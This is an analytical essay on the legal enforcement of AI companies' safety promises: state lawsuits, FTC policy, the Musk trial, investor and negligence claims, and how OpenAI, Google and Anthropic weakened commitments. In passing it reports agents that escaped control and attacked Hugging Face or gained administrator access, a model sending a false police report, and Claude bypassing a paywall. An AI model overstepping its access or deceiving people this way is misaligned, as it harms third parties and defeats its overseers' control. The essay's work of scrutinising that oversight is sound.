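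Bonta has called the attack one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody. The incidents still matter to the deception claim because there were more of them than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and leaving out an important fact can mislead as much as a false statement.

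Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If OpenAI told the public that it was following them, the failure is evidence that its statement was false. The state could win on this ground without proving that OpenAI breached the restructuring agreements or SB 53, which has its own ban on misleading statements.

### The public nuisance claim

In its second claim, California argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of the tests. The claim therefore covers people who never bought anything from OpenAI, whom deception law protects poorly, and it doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said.

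California courts have applied nuisance law broadly. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay for dealing with lead paint in homes, decades after they had promoted it. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because it was running the dangerous tests itself, while the paint companies had sold the hazard to others. But the attack on Hugging Face is over, whereas the lead paint was still on the walls, so the state will have to show that the danger continues. It alleges that OpenAI is developing much more capable models and cites further attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

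OpenAI will presumably argue that it has since fixed the weaknesses. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its controls on agents, isolating test environments further and spending significantly more on intervening when models misbehave. These are new public promises that a regulator could check more easily than most of the old ones.

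### What California wants, and OpenAI's reply

The state wants an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the practices, an end to the nuisance, the return of money that people lost, and civil penalties. NPR writes that it also wants "monetary damages", but the complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Anyone harmed by an escaped agent would therefore probably need to bring a separate claim to recover the full loss.

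Profits may be hard to calculate, because customers paid for ChatGPT and other released products, not the experimental models that escaped. The injunction could affect OpenAI far more, because a judge could require it to keep safeguards on during certain tests or have people watch those tests. No customer could demand that under a contract.

In its defence, OpenAI cites its published reports and new safeguards. It says it also notified the affected organisations and set up a process for finding and disclosing further incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

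OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some truth. Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, and the advocacy groups' complaint describes an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the objection is a poor answer to the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told people about its own testing. If every laboratory struggles to contain its agents, a laboratory that claimed to have them under constant oversight was taking an even greater risk. The objection is more useful against the nuisance claim, because OpenAI can argue that nobody in the industry yet knows how to test such models without some danger.

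OpenAI also says little in its reply about Bonta's complaint that it obstructed his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The company says it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### How large the penalty could be

The amount requested in the complaint is $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, and both the nonprofit and the PBC are liable, the total would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a negligible amount for a company valued at more than $850 billion.

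Counting differently changes the result enormously. In the table, the 365 days and the one million readers are assumptions, while 700 is the approximate number of agents alleged to have taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| A day on which a misleading statement was online | 365 | $1.825 million |
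| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A Californian who read a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Counting each loss of control as a violation suits a claim that the testing was unfair or unlawful, but it fits a deception claim poorly because an agent's escape is not a statement to the public. In false advertising cases, California courts have counted violations per recipient of a message, per marketing communication, or per day. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted each communication as a violation.

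Judges have no fixed rule for choosing the unit. The UCL requires the court to consider, among other things, how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's wealth. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so a judgment for the theoretical maximum of $5 billion is unlikely. The nonprofit could halve any of these totals by persuading the court that only the PBC was responsible for the tests and statements.

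### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over the safety of its consumer product. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It opens with OpenAI's page on parental controls and disputes what the page says.

The statements at issue include OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers and its claim that safety is "core to our mission". Florida also objects to advertisements that promote the chatbot for tasks as serious as managing healthcare without disclosing that it can make mistakes. Florida contrasts these statements and advertisements with allegations that ChatGPT has encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide, helped mass shooters and collected children's data without parental oversight.

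Florida should find materiality easier to prove than California will, since a parent may well let a teenager use a chatbot because its maker calls it safe. Florida has more trouble with vagueness, because a company can have safety at the core of its mission and still sell a product that sometimes causes harm. OpenAI can argue that nobody takes such a phrase as a guarantee. The assurances aimed at parents are better evidence than the statement about its mission.

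Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It alleges that he directed the design, safety policies and release of ChatGPT and approved the deceptive conduct. If a court accepts that, an executive who approves a misleading safety claim could be liable along with the company. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times what California is seeking. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot by the time California filed its suit.

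### The FTC's inquiry and its proposal on steering

The FTC could bring the same kind of case nationwide. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The investigation may end without a case. The press reported in 2023 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, and no public case appears to have followed. But the agency can compel companies to hand over documents, and internal messages showing that staff knew a safety claim was wrong would make deception much easier to prove.

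The FTC has also proposed a broader definition of deception. In a draft policy statement of 1 July 2026, it argued that consumers expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers and to pursue the objectives their users set, so a company that steers outputs towards some other objective is likely to deceive them unless it discloses this. Under that approach, a company could deceive people by omission, without making a promise.

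The FTC's proposal is mostly about ideology. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which the FTC fears could push companies to distort answers to avoid liability for discrimination. But the proposal's wording could also affect safety measures. Suppose a developer agrees with a government that its model will give deliberately incomplete answers to questions about dangerous viruses. A biology student who gets such an answer, with no sign that anything is missing, has not received what they asked for. An open refusal would carry less risk, because the student would see it and could look elsewhere.

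Reed Smith says companies could avoid the problem by disclosing such objectives repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. A paragraph deep in a safety framework might not be enough, because few users read these frameworks. A short notice in the product would be safer, and it needn't reveal which details the model withholds.

The FTC also claims that federal law overrides any state law that would force an AI company to deceive its customers. That claim is unlikely to threaten SB 53, which has no rules about what developers' models should answer. The FTC published the policy statement as a proposal, and even a final version would only set out how the agency reads Section 5, which a court could read differently.

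## Claims by partners, charities, investors and the public

Unlike an attorney general or the FTC, a private plaintiff needs a personal stake in the case, such as a signed contract, a donation, shares or an injury. The table lists the main routes under US law.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | A party to the contract | A binding promise and a breach; for damages, a loss | Damages, sometimes performance |
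| Claim as an intended beneficiary | Someone to whom the parties meant to give rights | That intention, and a breach | The same |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on a promise | A clear promise, reasonable reliance and a loss | Usually money, often only what the reliance cost |
| Breach of charitable trust | The attorney general, a trustee, sometimes a donor | That the charity held assets for a particular purpose and diverted them | Return of the assets to the charity, an injunction, removal of trustees |
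| PBC shareholder's suit | Shareholders with enough stock | That directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit | Mostly an injunction or a declaration |
| Securities fraud | People who bought or sold shares | A false and important statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that caused a loss | Damages |
| Negligence | Someone the developer harmed | A duty of care, carelessness and harm that resulted from it | Mostly damages |

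### Contracts, beneficiaries and reliance

A partner or evaluator with a signed contract has the simplest case but may struggle to get more than money. The plaintiff usually has to show harm that money could not repair before a judge will order a company to do something while the case continues.

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board responsibility for the brand's social mission. The board sued to stop Unilever from handing the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, but in 2022 a federal judge refused an injunction because the predicted harm was too speculative. The two sides settled and later went back to court over the settlement. Ben & Jerry's also accuses Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting its activism, according to Fortune (2026). By the magazine's count, only three for-profit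 companies have ever set up a guardian of their mission with power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit could likewise sue the PBC for ignoring the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but a model might be on sale long before a judge ruled.

An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract between two other parties. In California, the outsider must show that the parties wanted to benefit people like the outsider, and that allowing the lawsuit fits the contract's aims. An incidental benefit isn't enough. Courts are stricter about government contracts, since most of these help the public in some way. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let a California county sue drug makers for overcharging under the companies' agreements with the federal government, even though the county's clinics were entitled to the lower prices. An American who sued to enforce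 the ban on domestic surveillance in OpenAI's Pentagon contract would probably lose for the same reason.

A donor who gave money because of a promise can try promissory estoppel, as OpenAI's best-known donor did.

### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In February 2024 he sued it in a California state court for breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other claims. He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" with him, under which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, develop artificial general intelligence for humanity's benefit, and make its technology public unless safety required secrecy.

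Nobody had signed a document with that title. Musk assembled the agreement from several sources:

- In an email of June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied that he agreed.
- OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of December 2015 stated that the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable".
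- In September 2017, during an argument about creating a for-profit company, Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

This was weak evidence of a contract. An email about how to set up a laboratory is not clearly a promise to run it that way forever, and "when applicable" let OpenAI decide when to publish. OpenAI denied that any agreement existed. It also released a January 2016 exchange in which Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that the laboratory should become less open as it came closer to building advanced AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

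Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. That August he filed another in federal court with more claims. One was that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust, meaning it had accepted the money for a particular purpose and could use it only for that purpose.

### How Musk lost

Donors usually can't sue a charity over how it spends their money, because the law leaves that to attorneys general. Courts make exceptions for some donors who attached conditions to a gift. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's claim go to trial in spring 2026, so a large donor can at least get that far.

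The jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, under which a defendant must give up gains it would be unfair to keep. Judges traditionally decide such claims, so the jury was only advisory. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, reports that the nine jurors unanimously found on 18 May that Musk had brought both claims too late. As the verdict form required, they stopped there. The judge adopted their finding two days later. No one decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

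OpenAI had changed course publicly. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July, five years before Musk sued in federal court. If a developer makes someone a promise and then visibly changes direction, that person can't safely wait to see how the change turns out before suing.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI continued after the jury's verdict, which *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) described as the end of a $150 billion suit. Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the two claims so that he could appeal at once. By mid-August the judge had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. His remaining claims are mainly that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals. In June the judge expressed doubts about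 these claims, citing the "fierce competition" in AI, and in July she appointed a mediator.

Musk's case produced sworn testimony, including Zico Kolter's account of how the SSC had delayed models. But Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and the mediation also covers OpenAI's claims against him. Musk and OpenAI could settle on terms that suit them both and do nothing for the public.

### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

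Delaware lets shareholders sue if a public benefit corporation's directors fail to weigh the public benefit against profit. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

The difference is large for companies this valuable. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) gives estimates of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic's value after its share sale. At the top estimate, 2% would cost $40 billion, so a listing would cut the minimum holding by a factor of 20,000, to $2 million. At OpenAI, which is not listed and is worth more than $850 billion, a shareholder would need about $17 billion of stock.

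Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. Under Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute, directors have done enough if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. A board that discussed a model's dangers and released it anyway would usually meet this standard. A shareholder who sued because directors had given safety too much weight would face the same standard. PBC status is therefore more useful to directors who want to put safety ahead of revenue than to a shareholder who wants to make them do it. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner, but could have done so if Twitter had been a PBC.

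Anthropic says each share held by its public shareholders carries one vote, but the founders hold a majority of the votes and can outvote them. The Los Angeles Times columnist slightly overstates this in writing that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run.

That leaves Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the main check, but it has less control over the board than its majority of seats suggests. The Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. It also nominates a fourth, but Boston 25 News reports that this director can't join or leave the board without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

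### Investors who lost money

The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers any public statement that misleads people who buy or sell a company's shares. Someone who buys shares in a public offering also has an easier claim under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes the company liable for an important misstatement in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest.

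An informal post can make the person who wrote it liable to investors. In May 2022 Musk wrote that his purchase of Twitter was "temporarily on hold", and Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. A jury found in March 2026 that he had misled shareholders, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). The shareholders' lawyer estimates that Musk could owe $2.6 billion. On appeal, Musk argues that the shareholders did not prove that his statements caused their losses, and he disputes that every seller relied on those statements.

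Suppose a publicly traded developer tells investors that outside evaluators test every model before release, but its executives know that two models were released without that testing. A journalist reports this and the shares fall 10%. People who bought at the higher price can sue, but if the share price had not moved, they would have no loss to claim. Any damages would go to them, not to the people the untested models had put at risk.

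Investors therefore have good reason to check how a share-offering document describes a developer's safety framework. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) predicted in March that the first such filing would force a "legally enforceable accounting" of how a frontier AI company operates. Anthropic's October filing only partly confirms this, because the company is legally liable for the accuracy of its description but not obliged to keep operating that way. Google's 2004 share prospectus likewise featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was never binding.

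The cover of Anthropic's prospectus explains the Trust and the share classes at length but does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will admit embedded evaluators but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The 93 pages of risk factors include a warning that models could develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company also gives no assurance that it will achieve its stated purpose.

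These warnings concern safeguards that fail. Published accounts don't make clear whether the filing also discloses that the board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a buyer should check. Investors might have a claim if a prospectus presented the policy as a fixed limit, omitted the board's power to change it, and the board then used that power, but they would have little basis for one if the prospectus plainly disclosed the power. The same check is worth making for SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June.

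A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In 2023 the federal appeals court for California let investors sue Facebook over such a warning about outsiders misusing its users' data. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that Anthropic's models could gain access to other organisations' systems. The day before the filing, Reuters had reported a case in which Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The publicity would help Anthropic against a similar claim, because investors could not easily say it had hidden the danger.

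### Negligence and a developer's own rules

A person harmed by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence even if the developer made no promise. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, so if an escaped agent destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital would have a better case than a supplier that lost sales while the hospital was closed.

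A safety framework can help the hospital prove carelessness. California's supreme court decided in 1968 that a jury may treat an organisation's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though the rules don't set the legal standard. If a framework required a person to watch every hacking test and nobody was watching this one, the hospital could argue that the developer itself had considered the precaution reasonable. The hospital would still have to prove that someone watching would have noticed the escape in time to stop it.

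The developer would answer that its rule went beyond ordinary care, and that such claims discourage strict rules. But a company can't protect itself from these claims by having no rules. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for a loss in a storm because the boats lacked working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried such radios. Deleting the monitoring rule before the test wouldn't protect the developer either, because the old version would show that it knew of the precaution and thought it practical.

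Courts generally don't admit later precautions as proof of earlier negligence, so companies can improve their safeguards after an accident without giving plaintiffs evidence against them. OpenAI's new controls since the Hugging Face attack are therefore not an admission of negligence.

The damages from a very large disaster could also exceed what a developer can pay. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, which would cover most judgments. But the complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies points out that Anthropic told investors in an amended November filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

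### The public, and the suit to stop frontier development

Most safety promises are meant to protect people who have no contract with the developer, have not donated to it and own no shares in it. If a developer skips a promised test for biological weapons risks, it may slightly raise everyone's chance of dying in a pandemic, but anyone suing in federal court must show an injury that has happened or is imminent. By the time anyone can prove an injury, the promise has failed to prevent it, and compensation is a poor substitute for prevention. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation do not owe people a duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. The public therefore depends on attorneys general to enforce these promises, and they choose which cases to bring.

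On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. According to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny, the practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build artificial general intelligence at all.

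The suit relies on the companies' own warnings rather than on a broken promise. One such warning is Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the central allegation, that the companies know they have "no reliable method to control their AI systems". A developer that warns investors frankly to avoid a fraud claim therefore gives other plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger.

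Accounts differ on how broad an order the nonprofits want. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* describes a halt to developing or deploying new models, while Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* limits it to the most advanced ones. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), refers in its title to advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". Even the narrowest version would be an extraordinary order for one state judge to issue.

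The plaintiffs face several obstacles before a judge gets that far:

- They need to have lost money or property, and they rely on resources they diverted from other planned work.
- A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in a special way. The groups plead nuisance as the unlawful act behind their UCL claim, and the companies will probably say that this evades the rule.
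- California judges may decline UCL cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, which is a fair description of deciding whether anyone may build more powerful AI.
- They need evidence against each company. Every specific incident in the opening paragraph of their complaint involves a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX can object that they are being sued for what their rivals' models did.

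Public authorities have asked for less. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, Hindustan Times reports. A judge would struggle to apply that condition, because there is no agreed test of alignment. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That would be easier to supervise, since the court could appoint the overseer and read the reports. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

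## Revising, suspending or withdrawing a commitment

A company can often avoid being sued for breaking a promise by changing the promise first. The change is usually lawful if no counterparty has a right to the old version. Even when the change is lawful, the company may not have made it properly, which outsiders can often check by comparing documents and dates.

### Four ways a commitment ends

A company can rewrite a commitment, or keep the text and make an exception for one model or for a few weeks. It can also withdraw the commitment openly, or let it lapse, for instance by closing the team that was supposed to carry it out.

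Before revising, suspending or withdrawing a commitment, a company should check whether it owes the promise to anyone. OpenAI can't release itself from its memorandum with California by editing a policy, and SB 53 requires developers to publish some edits. The company then needs approval from whoever controls the text. Before the change takes effect, it should tell the people who rely on the promise, give its reasons, and explain what will serve the old promise's purpose.

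The check should include pledges that nobody can enforce. In an update before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented its Preparedness Framework to governments as progress on the commitments it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Withdrawing the framework without a replacement would undo something OpenAI had told governments it had done. Revising it would be consistent with the update, in which OpenAI called the framework a "living document".

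| How it ends | Proper steps | Signs that the company skipped them |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Publish both versions with dates, give a reason for each weakening, and apply the new text only to later decisions | The company lists a weakening as a clarification, or makes it days before a model would have failed the old test |
| Exception | Record in advance the rule, the model, the reason, the approver, the end date and the substitute protection; tell any counterparty | The company explains afterwards that the rule never applied, or sets no end date |
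| Lapse | Before the deadline, report what was done and decide whether to renew the promise | The responsible team is gone, but the promise is still online |
| Withdrawal | Get any release needed, give notice, name the promise that is ending, and state what replaces it | The company announces new principles without mentioning what it removed |

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

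On 4 February 2025 Google removed its entire list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. International law permits many weapons, so Google could now build one without breaking these principles. Compliance is also harder to check, because an outsider who learned of a weapons contract could have compared it with the old list but would now have to judge whether the oversight was appropriate.

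Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead the global contest for AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The argument is serious because armed forces will use AI whether or not Google sells it to them, and if it refuses, the work may just go to a supplier that tests its systems less carefully.

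Human Rights Watch replied that Google, an industry leader, was abandoning red lines it had set for itself, and that voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. The security argument also doesn't justify removing the entire list. Google could, for example, have allowed defensive systems and kept the ban on abusive surveillance.

Google had the power to drop its weapons pledge, and had warned in 2018 that the list containing it might change. But Hassabis and Manyika did not tell readers that the pledge was gone. People learned that from journalists who compared the two versions of the list.

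### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its other research groups. This doesn't explain the reported shortage of computing power, though it can be a good reason to close a team, since safety researchers who work apart from the people building the models may have little influence on them.

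OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which fixed the amount as of July 2023. If it had 100 units then and 1,000 units three years later, it would owe 20 units, or 2% of the later total. The promise was vague about timing because it set no yearly schedule. OpenAI could in theory deliver most of the 20% in the final months before July 2027, so nobody could prove in 2024 that it had broken the promise.

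OpenAI then changed what the promise covered. In the summer of 2024 it told US senators that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, but the 2023 announcement had named a much narrower purpose, aligning superintelligence.

The difference matters more now that OpenAI runs a new monitoring system, which it estimated in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI could count that computing power under the 2024 version but not under the 2023 version, because monitoring today's agents is not research into aligning future ones. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let anyone check whether it has met either version.

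### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. The developer writes this exception in advance.

Under the first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. Those limits didn't depend on what anyone else did. In April 2025 the company added a clause on rivals. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk, on three conditions:

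- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get the same help from a rival without safeguards, OpenAI's restrictions stop few of them and still hinder security staff doing legitimate work. The clause is also fairly narrow, since a forecast that a rival will soon release something dangerous is not enough to trigger it.

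The clause's weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the first condition is met, and the least careful rival sets the standard for the third. If every developer had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. Each might truthfully claim to have added little risk, even if together they had added a lot.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause, but rivals' deployments could still have influenced its decisions about safeguards.

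OpenAI also presented the change poorly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it advertised "stronger requirements" for what counts as minimising a risk. The change log lists the new clause under "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", although a new ground for lowering safeguards is more than a clarification.

Anthropic added such a clause before OpenAI did, in October 2024. Its trigger was looser, because a rival only had to be about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser still. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but set no test for deciding that.

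### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with the firmest promise any large developer had made. The company loosened it in stages.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless project by a clearly bad actor |
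| 2.0, October 2024 | To have the required safeguards in place before going past a danger threshold | If a rival had passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Whenever it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor |

Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, which by then had a large exception. In its place Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

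Anthropic's withdrawal was procedurally better than Google's. Anthropic kept the earlier versions online, explained why it no longer wanted to be bound alone, and described what would come next. The timing looked bad because the new policy took effect in the same week that the Pentagon broke with the company over limits on its use of Claude. A promise to pause training had no bearing on those limits.

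Anthropic's earlier revision, in May 2025, is harder to defend. About a week before releasing its first model under its stricter security standard, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Rost notes that outside observers saw the revision as weakening several commitments, and that no external body could object or demand a justification.

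Later versions, up to 3.4 in July 2026, have added some checks, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in outside reviews, but have not restored the old promise. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by pointing to the danger that rivals' models already pose.

### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that stopped would lose revenue, staff and access to the newest models, which it needs for safety research, and governments would have less reason to listen to it. Anthropic also pointed out that no company can build the strongest security alone, because keeping out a determined state probably takes a government's help.

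A hypothetical example shows when this argument works. Suppose five developers are each training a dangerous model. Four of them each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the fifth is considering a pause.

| Chance of at least one catastrophe | The fifth is careful (0.5%) | The fifth is like the rest (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| The fifth pauses and the others carry on as before | 7.8% | 7.8% |
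| The fifth pauses, and the others speed up and reach 2.2% each | 8.5% | 8.5% |

A careful developer's pause does little good even if its rivals don't react, and does harm if they become only slightly more reckless. If the pausing developer is as dangerous as its rivals, its pause lowers the total risk in both cases.

The old pledge applied only when Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate for the model it was building. This is a problem for Anthropic's argument, because in that situation the company has less reason to assume that it is much safer than its rivals. Anthropic would have to reply that its safeguards can be inadequate and still be better than everyone else's. That may be true, but Anthropic itself would be judging whether it is.

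Critics add that Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had ever had to halt a model under it. Every other developer can make the same argument about competition, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Rost describes the result as steady erosion, because each company that weakens its standards gives the others a reason to follow.

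The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that a developer can stop on its own. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks that summer. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. The delay came months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

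But these pauses lasted weeks. Anthropic's argument is about pausing until the safeguards are ready, which could take years. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing safeguards

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level, the higher of the framework's two danger levels, and wrote no detailed safeguards for one. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model only until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the new version, noted the gap.

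Sixteen months later OpenAI still hadn't filled it.

- 7 August 2026: in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company discloses that it cannot rule out that Astra has Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before.
- 18 August: it describes new safeguards and announces that it will change the Preparedness Framework. Many Astra workloads remain paused, while others continue under stricter controls.
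- 28 August: it restarts its largest training run, for future versions of Astra.
- 1 September: it designates Astra as Critical and declares the safeguards sufficient for release.
- 3 September: it releases the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need" when it should have been applying standards it already had. The group credits the company for announcing a rewrite, but objects that it did so only after a serious incident.

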